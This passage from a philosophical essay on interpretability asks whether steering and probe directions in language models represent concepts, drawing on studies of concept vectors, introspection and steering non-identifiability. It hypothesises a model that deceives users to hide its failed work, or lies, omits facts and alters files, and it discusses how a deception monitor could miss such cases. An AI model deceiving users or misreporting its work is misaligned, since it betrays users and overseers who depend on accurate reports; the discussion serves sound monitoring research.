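Piantadosi and Hill (2022) argue in *Meaning without reference in large language models* that language models already have some of these links. Their main example is the postage stamp. We can imagine stamps made of glass, stamps bigger than a house, or stamps for ants that consist of a scent. No physical feature seems essential, and nobody has considered every possible stamp. Roughly, something is a stamp because you pay for it and attach it to a letter so that someone will deliver the letter. A model that has learned how stamps relate to payment, letters and delivery has therefore learned an important part of the concept, even though it has never come across a stamp.

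They argue that text can teach these relations because people who had the concepts wrote it. They compare this to working out a theory of gravity from the moon's movements, which gravity produced. They don't claim that the resulting concepts fully match ours. The octopus that listens in on the telegraph cable lacks the part of the coconut concept that would let it recognize a coconut, much as people once lacked the part of the water concept that involves hydrogen.

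On this account, what a model means depends only on the relations between its internal states, so we can't learn it from the training data or the training objective. This is the opposite of the selection view. The file of random numbers that happens to match Claude's weights would have the same concepts as Claude, because its states would be related in the same way.

Much of the evidence that Piantadosi and Hill cite about internal states concerns similarity. For example, the geometry of colour words in a model trained on text resembles the geometry of human colour perception. But inference, unlike similarity, is often asymmetric. Being a dog implies being an animal, but not the reverse. If a direction has the conceptual role of "dog", activating it should support the conclusion "animal" more than activating "animal" supports the conclusion "dog".

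### A test with mathematical concepts

This is hard to test with everyday concepts, because people disagree about what follows from what. Gangloff (2026), in *Concept vectors reflect only the symmetric part of the conceptual structure*, instead used mathematics, where definitions determine what follows. For example, an abelian group is a group in which the order of combining two elements does not affect the result. Every abelian group is therefore a group, but many groups are not abelian.

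Gangloff collected 201 concepts, including 101 kinds of structure, such as groups and metric spaces, 35 techniques, such as induction, and 18 particular objects, such as the integers. An inclusion graph links the structures with arrows from narrower to broader ones. For each concept, a language model wrote up to 90 short texts that used the concept. The model was told not to name the concept, but 38% of the texts did. Gangloff then made concept vectors in much the same way as the emotion vectors, but used only the activation at the last token of each text.

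Steering with these vectors worked poorly. Gangloff used two reasoning models, with 7 and 32 billion parameters, that DeepSeek had made from Qwen models, and measured steering strength as a multiple of the length of a typical activation. In one experiment, Gangloff added the vector for a broader concept to texts about a narrower one. This raised the text's projection onto that vector only at strengths between 0.15 and 0.55 in the larger model and between 0.36 and 0.55 in the smaller one. Weaker steering had no clear effect, and stronger steering made the text incoherent.

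Even within this range, steering hardly changed the content. On prompts such as "How many seconds are in a week?", the smaller model used the concept's name at most once in 10,000 words, with or without steering. Gangloff also had another language model judge which of two texts was more about the concept. Inserting one sentence about the concept into a text raised the text's projection onto the concept vector by 0.15 standard deviations, and the judge detected the difference. Steering raised the projection by as much as 0.21, but the judge could not detect a difference. A text can therefore score higher on a concept vector without being noticeably more about the concept. Steering did have an effect where the concept was already relevant. In texts about a narrower concept, adding the broader concept's vector raised the frequency of that concept's name from 0.51 to 0.73 per 100 words.

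To explain the weak effect, Gangloff compared each concept vector, which is a reading vector, with the writing vector that most raises the probability of the concept's name. For mathematical concepts, their median cosine was 0.02 in the smaller model and 0.01 in the larger one. For emotions, the averages were 0.06 and 0.09. All of these angles are close to 90 degrees (a cosine of 0.09 is about 85 degrees), but a vector with a cosine of 0.01 must be 100 times as long as the writing vector to promote the name as strongly, compared with 11 times for a cosine of 0.09. When Gangloff ranked all tokens by how much a concept vector promoted them in the larger model, the name's first token typically ranked between 20th and 40th for emotions, and between 16,000th and 29,000th for technical mathematical terms.

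On a conceptual-role account, none of this counts against the mathematical vectors, because someone can understand what a monoid is without being inclined to say "monoid". If anything, the comparison suggests that emotion vectors steer better partly because they lie closer to the emotion's name, and that closeness has little to do with inference.

### Closeness without inclusion

The inclusion graph provides a more relevant test. Suppose the vector for "animal" is (1, 0) and the vector for "dog" is (1, 1), where the second number stands for whatever distinguishes dogs from other animals. Texts about dogs project onto the "animal" vector as strongly as texts about animals do, for a ratio of 1. Texts about animals project onto the "dog" vector only half as strongly as texts about dogs do, for a ratio of 0.5. Gangloff calculated the same ratios in four models for 520 pairs, each made up of a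 narrower and a broader structure.

The ratio fell steadily with distance in the graph. In one model it was 0.42 for structures three steps apart and 0.26 for those five steps apart. But at equal distances, texts about a structure scored no higher on a broader structure that included it than on an unrelated one. The ratio from narrower to broader exceeded the reverse ratio in only 54 to 59% of pairs, and the margin of error always included 50%. The vectors therefore showed how close two concepts were, but not which one included the other.

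However, the ratio is a limited test of inclusion. The ratio from c to c′ is the dot product of their vectors divided by the squared length of the vector for c′. Reversing the order changes only which length we divide by. The comparison between the two orders therefore depends only on which vector is longer, apart from a correction that stops Gangloff from scoring a text with a vector made from that text. In the toy example, "dog" includes "animal" only in the sense that (1, 1) is longer than (1, 0). Directions all have length one, so the ratio between two directions is the same in both orders.

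Gangloff repeated the analysis using only how often words and pairs of neighbouring words occurred in the texts. These word statistics reflected closeness at least as well as the concept vectors did. After Gangloff removed the part of the model's ratios that word statistics could predict, the rest no longer depended on distance. Barenholtz's results for emotion stories were similar, but in Gangloff's study we can also compare the vectors with an exact account of how the concepts are related.

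The vectors did not combine as definitions do, either. A monoid is a semigroup with an identity element, so we might expect its vector to be roughly the sum of the vectors for "semigroup" and "identity element". Across 14 structures, the best combination of vectors for the concepts in a structure's definition explained about 20% of that structure's vector, while vectors for randomly chosen concepts explained 12 to 17%.

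### What the model knows and the vector misses

Gangloff then showed that the models represent more than these vectors capture. Gangloff tested this with membership, another one-way relation. The integers are an abelian group, but the reverse makes no sense. The hardest cases were near misses, such as the symmetric group S₃ (the six ways to rearrange three objects), which is a group but not an abelian one.

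Gangloff trained a probe on the activation at the end of statements such as "S₃ is an abelian group" to predict whether they were true. On structures absent from its training data, the probe ranked a true statement above a near miss about 85% of the time in the smaller model and 98% in the larger one. A probe trained on word counts was right only 20% of the time, much worse than guessing. The original concept vectors distinguished members from non-members little better than chance in most cases. Texts about S₃, which is not abelian, scored higher on "abelian group" than texts about the integers.

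Gangloff got much better results with a new difference-in-means vector, made from activations at the names of members and non-members in questions such as "Is S₃ an abelian group?" This "question direction" ranked members above non-members 82 to 89% of the time on questions about objects not used to make it, but it got at most two of six comparisons right on near misses in ordinary texts. The original concept vectors were also differences between averages, so their failure came from the choice of texts, token position and baseline.

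As Gangloff says, the probe uses a truth direction that all the structures share, so it does not identify a vehicle for the concept of an abelian group. The probe still provides evidence about conceptual role, because the model can represent "S₃ is an abelian group" as false and "S₃ is a group" as true only if its earlier layers have combined the object with each structure correctly. This is also the kind of combination that Evans's constraint requires, at least within this part of mathematics.

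These results suggest that the angle between two directions is the wrong test for an inferential link between them. English speakers infer "animal" from "dog" even though the word "dog" does not contain the word "animal". A model's weights could likewise lead from a "dog" direction to the conclusion "animal" even if the "dog" and "animal" directions were perpendicular.

A better test would activate one concept and check which inferences the model makes. Suppose a model reads about an unknown thing in a box, and researchers add the "dog" direction at the word "thing". The model should become more confident that the thing breathes and that it barks, but not that it is made of metal. Adding "animal" instead should also make the model more confident that the thing breathes, but should raise its confidence that the thing barks much less. A mere association between the words "dog" and "animal"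 would be more likely to be symmetric.

### Do the same vectors work across languages and formats?

A concept should also be available regardless of a question's language or format. In *Causality ≠ Invariance*, Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2026) tested this with seven relations, such as antonym, synonym and cause to effect, in four models with 7 to 72 billion parameters. Each prompt gave a few examples of a relation, such as "hot → cold", and then a new word for the model to pair in the same way. The prompts were open-ended in English, open-ended in another language, or multiple-choice.

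Earlier researchers had found that a model's performance on such tasks depends mostly on a few attention heads, the parallel units that make up attention in each layer. Adding up these heads' outputs gives a function vector, which can make a model perform the task in a new context. To find the heads, Opiełka and colleagues gave the model prompts with mismatched examples, such as "house → cold", and replaced one head's output at a time with its average output on prompts with correctly matched examples. They built the function vector from the heads whose replacement most raised the probability of the right answer.

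They selected a second set of heads that produced similar outputs for prompts with the same relation, whatever the format. The paper calls the sum of these heads' outputs a concept vector, but "format-invariant vector" is a clearer name because it is quite different from Gangloff's concept vector. The two methods chose almost entirely different heads, with no overlap between their top fives in any of the four models.

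Function vectors for the same relation were nearly perpendicular when they came from open-ended and multiple-choice prompts. Steering showed the difference clearly. In one test, the prompt mixed examples of antonyms with examples of translation into French and ended with "salty". Without steering, Llama 3.1 70B favoured the French translation and gave "sweet" a probability of 2%. The table shows which token gained the most probability, in percentage points, when the researchers added a vector for antonyms:

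| Source of the vector | Function vector | Format-invariant vector |
|---|---|---|
| English, open-ended | "sweet" (+56) | "sweet" (+49) |
| French, open-ended | "su", as in *sucré* (+31) | "sweet" (+54) |
| English, multiple-choice | opening bracket (+53) | "sweet" (+35) |

The vectors that drive a task change with the question format, and in the larger models they also encode the language of the prompts they came from. The French function vector seems to combine "antonym" with "answer in French", and the multiple-choice one mostly makes the model more likely to write the bracket that begins an answer. These vectors look more like instructions for what to write next than concepts that a model could use in any thought.

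The format-invariant vectors are better candidates for concepts, but they generally steered less strongly and had little effect on prompts without examples. When Opiełka and colleagues repeated their search for effective heads by transferring outputs from one format to another, they still found the function-vector heads rather than the format-invariant ones. If we chose directions only by how strongly they steer, we would tend to choose the less general representation.

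### When a model names an added concept

In another kind of experiment, the model itself reports what researchers have added to its activations. Lindsey (2026) calls this concept injection in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*. To make a vector for a word such as "bread", Lindsey took a Claude model's activation just before its reply to "Tell me about bread" and subtracted the average activation for other words. Lindsey then told the model that researchers might inject thoughts into it and asked whether it detected one and, if so, what it was about.

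Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded in about 20% of trials at the best layer and strength. It never reported an injected thought in 100 trials without one. Its failures varied. In one, with the "ocean" vector added, it denied detecting anything and then remarked that the ocean was calm.

Lindsey considers whether the vector only pushes the model towards a word. If we ask a model what it is thinking about and add a vector that makes it say "love", it may start with "I am thinking about" and the vector may then supply "love", without the model making any judgement about its own state. Lindsey therefore counted a trial as a success only if the model reported an injected thought before it mentioned the concept. The same vectors did not make Claude say yes more often to unrelated questions. Claude also did not seem to say yes just so that it could talk about the concept, since it did about as well (18%)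 when it could say no and then talk about any concept.

*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) studied open-weight models, mainly the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3, and found that detecting an injection and identifying the concept rely on largely separate mechanisms. For detection, some features in the layers after the injection respond to many kinds of disturbance and suppress other features that would otherwise lead the model to answer "No". Identification happens mostly in later layers, and the paper points out that it is unsurprising if adding a "bread" direction in a late layer makes the model output "bread".

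Models could distinguish trials with an injection from those without only after further training. The pre-trained Gemma model reported detecting an injected thought in about 40% of trials, whether or not there was one. Further training also made models less likely to report what they detected. Ablating Gemma's refusal direction raised detection from 10.8% to 63.8% and false reports from 0% to 7.3%. A model's failure to report an added vector is therefore weak evidence that the vector means nothing to it.

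Separating the two mechanisms makes a successful report weaker evidence of a concept. The model can detect that something is unusual without using the content of the vector. In Lindsey's experiments, sufficiently strong random vectors led to reports of an injected thought in 9 of 100 trials. The model can then name the concept because the vector promotes its name. Together, these mechanisms could produce "I detect a thought about bread" in a model that draws no conclusions from "bread".

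Another of Lindsey's experiments comes closer to showing a role in judgement. The researcher put the word "bread" into Claude's reply where it made no sense, then asked whether Claude had meant to say it. Claude usually called it an accident. If the researcher had also added the "bread" vector to the activations before that reply, Claude tended to accept the word as intended. The vector changed Claude's judgement about the word, not just the chance of saying it. But Claude would only need to check whether the word matched its earlier activations, which it could do without knowing what bread is.

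Researchers could test for a concept by asking the model about its consequences. With the "bread" direction added, the model should answer yes when asked whether the injected thought is about something people eat, and no when asked whether it is about something they wear. With "coat" added, the answers should be reversed. A direction that only made the model more likely to answer yes would fail this test. So would one that only made a single word more likely, unless the model first produced that word and then reasoned from it.

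Another objection is that the vector depends on the contrast set, the other words whose average activation the researchers subtract. Suppose "bread" has the activation (1, 1), where the first number stands for food and the second for baking. If the contrast set is a wide range of words that average (0, 0), the vector for "bread" is (1, 1). If it consists of other foods that average (1, 0), the vector is (0, 1), which has no food component. Both are vectors for "bread", but we would expect them to lead to different conclusions. If a model reported different thoughts for the two, its reports would partly reflect the researchers' choice of contrast set.

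A larger set of random words reduces this problem, because the averages of two such sets tend to be similar, but researchers still have to choose which kinds of words to draw from. The problem is most serious for one-way inferences. For example, the subtraction used to make the emotion vectors removes whatever the emotions have in common, so the "afraid" vector may carry little of the information that fear is an emotion. Researchers can check how much this matters by making several vectors for the same word with different contrast sets and comparing the model's answers.

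### Which links count?

Jerry Fodor and Ernest Lepore raised the best-known objection to conceptual-role accounts. If a concept's meaning depends on all of its links, a view called holism, then two people who disagree about anything relevant have different concepts. Someone who thinks that most salespeople are deceptive would draw different conclusions from "deceptive" than someone who doesn't, so the two could never discuss the same thing. Holism would also mean that no two language models share a concept and that further training changes every concept it touches, so a direction that represented deception in one version of Claude could not represent exactly that in the next.

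Fodor and Lepore reject the reply that similar concepts are good enough. They argue that we cannot measure how similar two concepts are without already knowing which concepts are the same. Two people make the same inference only if its premises and conclusions contain the same concepts, and whether they do is what we were trying to find out.

Another reply is that the only links that count are those that hold because of what the words mean, such as "vixens are female" but not "vixens live in my garden." Since W. V. Quine attacked this distinction in the 1950s, many philosophers have doubted that anyone can draw it in a principled way. Yet conceptual-role accounts seem to need it for another reason. The meaning of "cars pollute" should depend only on its parts and how they combine, but what we infer from it also depends on what else we believe about cars. *Holism, Hyper-analyticity and Hyper-compositionality*,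 Block's 1993 reply, describes this difficulty as three claims that cannot all be true: that inferential role determines meaning, that meanings combine in this way, and that there is no distinction between the two kinds of link.

In *Sparse Auto-Encoders and Holism about Large Language Models*, Grindrod (2026) defends a reply based on similarity. Two models may place a word at quite different points in spaces of different sizes, but we can still compare its nearest neighbours in each. The more neighbours the word has in common across the two models, the more alike its meaning is in them, and no single space has to be the correct one.

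This gives similarity a clear meaning, but it matches neighbours by their spelling, which directions don't have. We would first have to decide which direction in one model corresponds to which in the other, and that is the same problem Fodor and Lepore raised. Piantadosi and Hill mention that researchers have aligned word vectors from two languages well enough to translate between them, without being told which words match. The overall pattern of similarities can therefore be distinctive enough to determine the pairs. Gangloff's results suggest that closeness still leaves out which concept includes which. Two models could give a word the same neighbours and yet make different inferences from it.

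SAE features might seem to offer a way out of holism. If the meaning of "king" consists of features such as "royal", "male" and "leader", two models could share the concept by sharing a few of these features, whatever else they disagreed about. Because an SAE rebuilds each activation from its features, it may seem that the features must be the parts of the activation's meaning.

Grindrod replies with an analogy. If you printed each English word on a sheet of paper and cut each sheet into ten strips, you could rebuild many words from a shared stock of strips, but the strips would not be parts of the words' meanings. Features are more promising than strips because people can often interpret them, but few of the features Grindrod examines seem to be basic meanings. In a line from *Moby Dick*, the word "growing" mainly activates four features: one for forms of "grow", one for words ending in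 "-ing", one apparently for first-person verbs about the passage of time, and one for verbs about the body. The first contributes most, and it is hardly simpler than the word it is supposed to explain. Other features respond to sports injuries, video compression or pilots' qualifications.

The number of features is also a problem. Researchers have trained SAEs with from about 4,000 to 34 million features, and the largest have far more features than the language has words. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) also casts doubt on whether SAEs find a unique and complete list of basic features. Grindrod concludes that holism about language models survives as long as the features are countable.

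I think this argument succeeds against the claim that SAE features are the basic parts of meaning, but it doesn't show that every link matters equally. Researchers can choose the links to test without a general theory of which ones make up a concept. For deception, the link to an intended false belief is a better choice than the link to fraud or to guilt, because someone who rejected that link would hardly be talking about deception. Two models that inferred an intended false belief from deception could share the concept in the sense that matters for the test, even if they gave different answers about how common deception is or whether it is ever justified.

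## The view that representation depends on the purpose of the explanation

If researchers can choose which inferential links to test based on what they want to find out, perhaps they can choose a standard for representation in the same way. On this purpose-relative view, we can define "represents" in several ways, and the best definition depends on what we want to explain. Once we know what information a direction carries, what form it is in and what the later layers do with it, there is no further fact about whether it represents deception. The accounts so far mostly assume that there is such a fact, and disagree about what determines it.

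Williams and colleagues defend a similar view about how to divide a network into parts. Biologists study ecosystems, organs, cells and molecules, and none of these is the one correct level. Likewise, the best way to divide up a language model may depend on whether researchers want to control its outputs, understand how it generalises or detect deception.

### Four aspects and three levels

The most detailed version of the view comes from a group of philosophers, neuroscientists and computer scientists. Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026), in *Use and usability*, doubt that even they could all agree on one definition of representation. Instead they distinguish four aspects of an internal state, which we can illustrate with a rat looking for food in a maze:

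- Information: the state correlates with something, such as the texture of the maze's walls.
- Usefulness: the information matters for the system's goals. Wall texture may not help the rat find its way through the maze, but it would help the rat climb out.
- Usable format: the rest of the system could easily extract the information. The signals leaving the rat's eye carry information about which object it is looking at, but its brain needs several more stages of processing to make that information accessible.
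- Actual use: the state affects what the system does next.

Baker and colleagues use these to define three levels of representation. At Level 1, a state represents whatever it carries information about. At Level 2, the information must also be useful, in a usable format, or both. At Level 3, the system must actually use the state. They do not rank the levels, because each suits a different kind of research.

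Suppose a model reads a supplier's statement about some parts. One number in its activation, a, is +1 if the supplier says the parts work and −1 if the supplier says they are faulty. Another number, b, is +1 if the supplier believes they work and −1 if the supplier believes they are faulty. The supplier is insincere whenever a and b differ, and all four combinations are equally common. The activation then carries complete information about insincerity, so it represents insincerity at Level 1. But no linear probe can classify more than three of the four combinations correctly. If the next layer computes c = −ab, which is +1 for insincere statements and −1 for sincere ones, a linear probe on c is always right. The layer adds no information but makes the existing information usable, as Level 2 requires. Whether the model represents insincerity at Level 3 depends on what the later layers do with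 c.

Level 1 is enough for researchers who want to measure how much information each layer keeps or discards. But like the simplest informational account, it does not allow for a representation to be wrong.

Level 2 explains how a system could do something, and why it needs several layers to do it. It also allows for error. An area of the brain that responds to faces may also respond to an electrical outlet that looks like a face. This response is a mistake if we assume that the area's task is to recognise people. But the researcher chose that task, and Level 2 offers no way to settle a disagreement about it. Whether information is usable also depends on who is using it, since an encrypted file represents its original contents only for someone who has the key.

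Level 3 explains how a system produces its behaviour. Stimulating one area of a monkey's visual cortex changes its judgements about which way a field of dots is moving, but stimulating other areas that carry the same information might not. Level 3 leaves out states that will affect behaviour only later. Someone who has memorised a foreign phrase by its sound can't use it to understand anybody until they learn the language. Similarly, a direction that has no effect on a model's output now might gain one through further training.

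The three kinds of result that interpretability researchers most often report fit into this scheme as follows:

| Result | Level | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| A probe of any kind succeeds | 1 | Whether later layers could easily extract the information |
| A linear probe succeeds on a property that matters for the task | 2 | Whether later layers do extract it |
| Steering changes the output | 3, in part | Whether the state has this effect at its normal values, and because of the information it carries |

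Baker and colleagues place interventions on language models at Level 3 without the qualification "in part". Yet they point out that a stroke could change how a frog snaps at prey, and so could stimulating exactly the neurons that make it hallucinate a worm. Only the second works through what the frog's brain represents. We can't tell from steering alone which of these cases it resembles.

The levels also help explain why papers on this subject can be hard to compare. At a conference in 2024, Baker and colleagues informally asked visitors to their poster which level they used when thinking about representation and which they used when publishing. Some used a lower level in their publications than in their thinking, but nobody used a higher one. A researcher may therefore write "represents" to mean that the model actually uses the information, when the evidence shows only that the information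 is present.

### Representation as a way of modelling

Baker and colleagues conclude that, because there are so many ways of being a representation, the question of which one "really" is a representation no longer matters much. Richmond, one of those colleagues, defends this conclusion at length in *What Is a Theory of Neural Representation For?*, using the example of a computer found on a beach. To work out how it operates, you would probably treat its electrical states as 1s and 0s and its circuits as logic gates. You could then use what you know about logic to predict what the circuits will do. Richmond thinks scientists do the same thing when they describe brain activity as representing faces or places. They use the relations between things in the world as a model of the relations between brain states.

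On this view, researchers still can't use any label they like, because their model of the system has to be accurate. For example, activity in a mouse's hippocampus correlates with both its location and the direction it intends to turn. But it correlates with the intention only because mice tend to move to one side as they prepare to turn, which is a good reason to describe the activity in terms of location. By the same standard, "deception" would be a good label for a direction if what we know about deception correctly predicted how the language model's states lead to one another. Evidence of an intention to mislead should activate the direction, an honest mistake should not, and its activation should lead the language model to predict that somebody will believe something false.

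### Interpreting the whole system

Baker and colleagues accept that a system could have representations at all three levels without believing or understanding anything. Interpretivists start with belief instead, which they attribute to the whole system. Philosophers such as Donald Davidson and Daniel Dennett study belief from the standpoint of someone trying to make sense of another person, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy article *The Indeterminacy of Translation and Radical Interpretation*. *The Relevance of Radical Interpretation* explains that, for Davidson, correct attributions of belief must respect norms of coherence and rationality. With Dennett's "intentional stance", we predict a system's behavior by working out which beliefs and desires it ought to have in its situation and then expecting it to act on them.

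One of Dennett's examples is a chess program that "thinks it should get its queen out early". This describes the program's play well, although no line of its code states such a rule. Similarly, a model might count as believing that a supplier is deceptive if that belief best explains why it warns the customer, checks the supplier's figures and gives sensible reasons when asked. The model could have this belief without any single direction representing it. Conversely, a linear probe might detect the supplier's deception in the activations of a model that still treats the supplier as honest. An interpretivist would then have little reason to say that the model believes the supplier is deceptive.

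If adding a vector makes a model mislead its users in many different ways, interpreters have reason to attribute different intentions to the steered model. But this doesn't make the vector an intention, just as a drink can make a shy person seek out company without being a desire for company.

Curry (2020), in *Interpretivism and norms*, argues that people attribute beliefs by many different standards, and that interpretivists should therefore accept that the question of what someone believes may have no single correct answer when interpreters disagree. One user might call a model deceptive because it regularly creates false impressions, while another might also require that it plan to create them. If Curry is right, there may be no further fact that would show either user to be mistaken.

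Critics prefer a stricter view on which internal states matter in their own right. In *Representation and Agency*, Shea contrasts approaches inspired by Dennett, where representing means showing a certain pattern of behaviour, with approaches that require real internal representations. The difference matters if two models have behaved identically in every test but work differently inside. An interpretivist can reply that the best interpretation must also cover what each model would do in other situations. This is a good reply, but researchers can't observe all those situations, and looking inside the models is one of the few ways to predict how they would behave in the rest.

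### Does the word still explain anything?

Ramsey (2007) argues in *Representation Reconsidered* that in many theories of the mind, "representation" has come to mean little more than an inner or causally relevant state. The claim that a system works by representing things should be interesting and might turn out to be false. But if every state that responds to an input and affects an output is a representation, we can hardly imagine a mechanism without any. In the book's first chapter, *Demands on a representational theory*, Ramsey compares theorists who use the word this way to a biologist who claims to have discovered a pump but, when asked how it pumps, says only that it absorbs a chemical, which makes it more like a sponge.

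The objection applies to steerable directions. If all we know about a direction is that some inputs activate it and that it changes some outputs, Ramsey would call it a relay. The roboticist Rodney Brooks described his own machines in similar terms around 1990. He said that at best "one number is passed from a process to another" (quoted in Müller 2007, *Is there a Future for AI without Representation?*), and took this as a reason to deny that the numbers were representations. A projection onto a direction is also just a number that some layers pass to others.

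Ramsey therefore asks for a job description that explains what a state does that makes it serve as a representation, and how its content is relevant to that job. Ramsey thinks the parts of an internal model can meet this demand when a system uses them roughly as we use a map. The Othello network's representation of the board is a good candidate, since the network uses it to work out which moves are legal.

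Ward (2026), in *Directive representation and the Job Description Challenge*, extends the demand to states that guide action. For Ward, such a state is a representation only if it can bring about the same outcome through different behaviours. An intention to get the last ingredient for dinner can lead someone to a shop, a neighbour or the garden, depending on the circumstances, whereas a nerve cell that makes a muscle contract is only a trigger because it always has the same effect. Small changes to the state must also make corresponding changes to the outcome, which rules out states that merely help with everything we do, such as those that keep us balanced.

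This view suggests a better steering experiment. If a vector always makes a model say "I have no record of that", it only triggers a fixed response. If it makes the model lie when a user asks a direct question, leave out a fact when nobody asks, and alter a file when the user is about to check it, the vector may represent the outcome of keeping the user ignorant. Researchers would have to specify the outcome in advance, since almost any set of behaviours has some result in common.

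Defenders of the purpose-relative view can reply to Ramsey that anyone who finds Level 1 trivial can insist on a stricter standard, such as Level 3 or Harding's or Yetman's conditions. But Level 3 isn't enough, because Ramsey thinks a causal role is too easy to have. In the earlier example of the model's warnings, a number could control the output without normally carrying information about deception. To answer Ramsey, the stricter standard has to connect the levels by requiring that the information a state carries help to explain why its effects are appropriate. Defenders can adopt this standard, but they then have to admit that it explains behaviour better than the others do.

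*Representation Re-construed* instead replies that scientists attribute this kind of representation only to systems they regard as organisms. This would stop representations from appearing everywhere. But whether a direction represents deception would then depend partly on whether we think of a language model as something like an organism, which doesn't help anyone predict what the model will do.

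### An alarm for deception

Suppose a safety team finds a direction that is strongly active whenever a model deceives users in test conversations. The team wants to use this direction as an alarm, so it needs to know whether the direction will still track deception in untested situations. If the right standard depends on the purpose, this purpose should determine which level to use.

Level 1 or 2 may not be enough, even though the team only wants to read the direction and doesn't care whether the model uses it. Müller describes a "Weather Rock" that hangs outside an Australian club, next to a sign explaining that when the rock is wet, it is raining. Visitors can use this information even though the rock doesn't, and we know why rain will keep making the rock wet. The team knows only that its direction has correlated with deception so far.

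Meeting Level 3 doesn't provide the missing reason, because a model that uses a direction in some of its deception may still deceive without activating it. Consider again the state that copies whether the prompt told the model to lie, and suppose that later layers use it to decide whether to say something false. In the test conversations, the state meets the requirements of all three levels: it carries information about deception, a linear probe can read it, and the model uses it. If 90% of the deceptive replies in those conversations follow an instruction to lie, the alarm catches 90% of them. Suppose that after release, the model deceives people mostly to hide its own failed work, and only 5% of its deceptive replies follow an instruction to lie. The alarm then catches only 5% of them.

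A good alarm also does not have to meet the requirements of Level 3. Doctors rely on the sound of a heartbeat, although it is only a by-product. A direction could likewise be a by-product of the process that produces every kind of deception in a model. It would be an excellent alarm even if no later layer used it, but the team would need to check it again after any further training, because nothing would prevent that training from removing it.

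The team's purpose therefore doesn't determine a level. Instead, it makes it important whether the causes that activate the direction are present in all kinds of deception and absent otherwise. This fact doesn't depend on anyone's purpose, and what the team decides to call a representation doesn't affect whether the alarm will go off.

Letting the team's use of the direction determine its content is also risky. Baker and colleagues allow that a state can acquire new content when someone outside the system uses it for a new task, as when a security system uses a person's brain activity as a password. In this sense, the direction would represent deception for the team as soon as the team used it as an alarm. Every deception it missed would then count as a misrepresentation, even though the miss might be evidence that the direction tracks instructions instead.

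The purpose does help determine which property the team should look for. Williams and colleagues imagine three mechanisms that withhold information. One hides dangerous abilities from regulators, another protects the home addresses of public figures, and the third withholds a diagnosis from someone with chest pain and tells them to seek emergency care. A direction active in all three cases might explain well when the model withholds information, but it would be a poor alarm for the team, which needs to detect only the first.

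After choosing the property, the team could make the direction from some kinds of deception and test it on a kind it left out. For example, it could use only lies that a prompt requested, then test whether the direction is active when the model hides a failed task without being told to. A good result would be better evidence about new situations than a stronger steering effect on the requested lies.

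## Whether a change in behaviour picks out one direction

The accounts of content discussed so far all concern what a given direction represents. Researchers often choose that direction because it steers well. But if many other directions would have changed the behaviour in the same way, a steering experiment can't show which direction, if any, represents the concept.

### The null-space argument

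Suppose that a model's activations consist of two numbers and that its output depends only on the first. Adding (1, 0), (1, 5) or (1, −3) then has exactly the same effect on the output, although the first two vectors are about 79 degrees apart. A researcher who found that adding (1, 5) made the model's writing more formal might call it the formality direction, but there would be equally good evidence for giving (1, 0) that name.

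Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, turn this into a general argument. A model outputs logits, the scores that it converts into probabilities for the next token. Adding a small vector v to an activation changes the logits by approximately Jv, where J, the Jacobian, is a table of how much each logit changes per unit of change in each number of the activation. The null space of J consists of every vector v₀ for which Jv₀ = 0. Adding v₀ to a steering vector doesn't change the output, because J(v + v₀) = Jv + Jv₀ = Jv. The same is true of any multiple of v₀, so infinitely many vectors have the same effect. Venkatesh and Kurapath therefore call steering vectors non-identifiable, meaning that behaviour alone cannot determine which one is right.

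This matters for monitoring as well as for labels. The activation (0, 1) has a projection of 0 onto (1, 0), but a projection of 0.98 onto (1, 5) rescaled to length one. Monitors that use two vectors with the same steering effect could therefore flag quite different texts.

The argument is only approximate, and the approximation gets worse as the added vector gets longer. J also differs from prompt to prompt, so v₀ has to be in its null space for every prompt. If the output on another prompt is the first number plus a fifth of the second, (1, 0) raises it by 1 and (1, 5) raises it by 2, so testing that prompt would tell them apart. J may also have no null space, since a model has tens of thousands of logits and only a few thousand numbers in each activation. But the argument would still work in practice if many directions had very little effect on the output.

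Steering can still identify the part of a vector that affects the output. In the example, that part is the first number, which is 1 in all the equivalent vectors. But steering does not show which of these vectors the model's own activations follow when a text is formal.

### Do different vectors really steer alike?

Venkatesh and Kurapath tested whether a change in behaviour picks out one direction in Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 3B, using five traits: formality, politeness, sentiment, truthfulness and agreeableness. For each trait, they made a difference-in-means vector from 50 pairs of prompts, steered the model with it and scored the text with classifiers. Then they added a random vector at right angles to the original and steered with the sum. Across ten random vectors per trait, the two sets of scores differed by an average of 0.12 standard deviations for Llama and 0.13 for Qwen. Venkatesh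 and Kurapath counted anything below 0.2 as negligible.

They also made a second vector for each trait from the direction in which the activations varied most. Its cosine with the difference-in-means vector ranged from −0.54 to +0.32, but the scores never differed by much more than a quarter of a standard deviation.

The test with random vectors is weaker than it looks, because a vector plus something at right angles to it still contains the whole original vector. The result shows that the addition did little harm, not that a different direction would have worked. The addition may also have been tiny by comparison. The random vectors had length one, while the steering vectors were unscaled differences between averages, which can be much longer. If a steering vector was 10 units long, the addition turned it by less than six degrees.

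In another test, Venkatesh and Kurapath made the random vector as long as the steering vector and measured the effect on the logits directly. For formality in Llama, steering moved the logits by 119 units, and adding the random vector moved them by a further 64. Across the ten combinations of trait and model, the random vector moved the logits between 0.54 and 1.05 times as far as the steering vector, so these random vectors were clearly not in the null space.

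Venkatesh and Kurapath emphasise a different comparison, in which adding the random vector changed the logits 0.47 to 0.73 times as much as replacing the steering vector with a random one of the same length. But a replacement takes one vector away and adds another at nearly right angles to it, so the activation moves about √2 times as far as it does when the random vector is added. A model equally sensitive to every direction would therefore give a ratio of about 1/√2, or 0.71. All five ratios for Qwen were between 0.67 and 0.73.

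Two vectors will also look equivalent if neither steers much. The tables of trait scores compare the steered outputs only with each other. Venkatesh and Kurapath write that the vectors reliably shift behaviour, and a graph of the scores starts from a steering strength of zero, but we would need the size of the shift for each trait to interpret the comparison.

The pair of vectors for sentiment in Llama, with a cosine of −0.54, shows why. Suppose that the two vectors are equally long and that their effects add up. The second vector then contains −0.54 times the first, which pushes sentiment the wrong way. To match the first vector's effect, the rest of the second vector, which is at right angles to the first and only 0.84 times as long, would have to contribute 1.54 times that effect. Directions at right angles to the first vector could then have a large effect on sentiment. It seems at least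 as likely that neither vector changed sentiment much.

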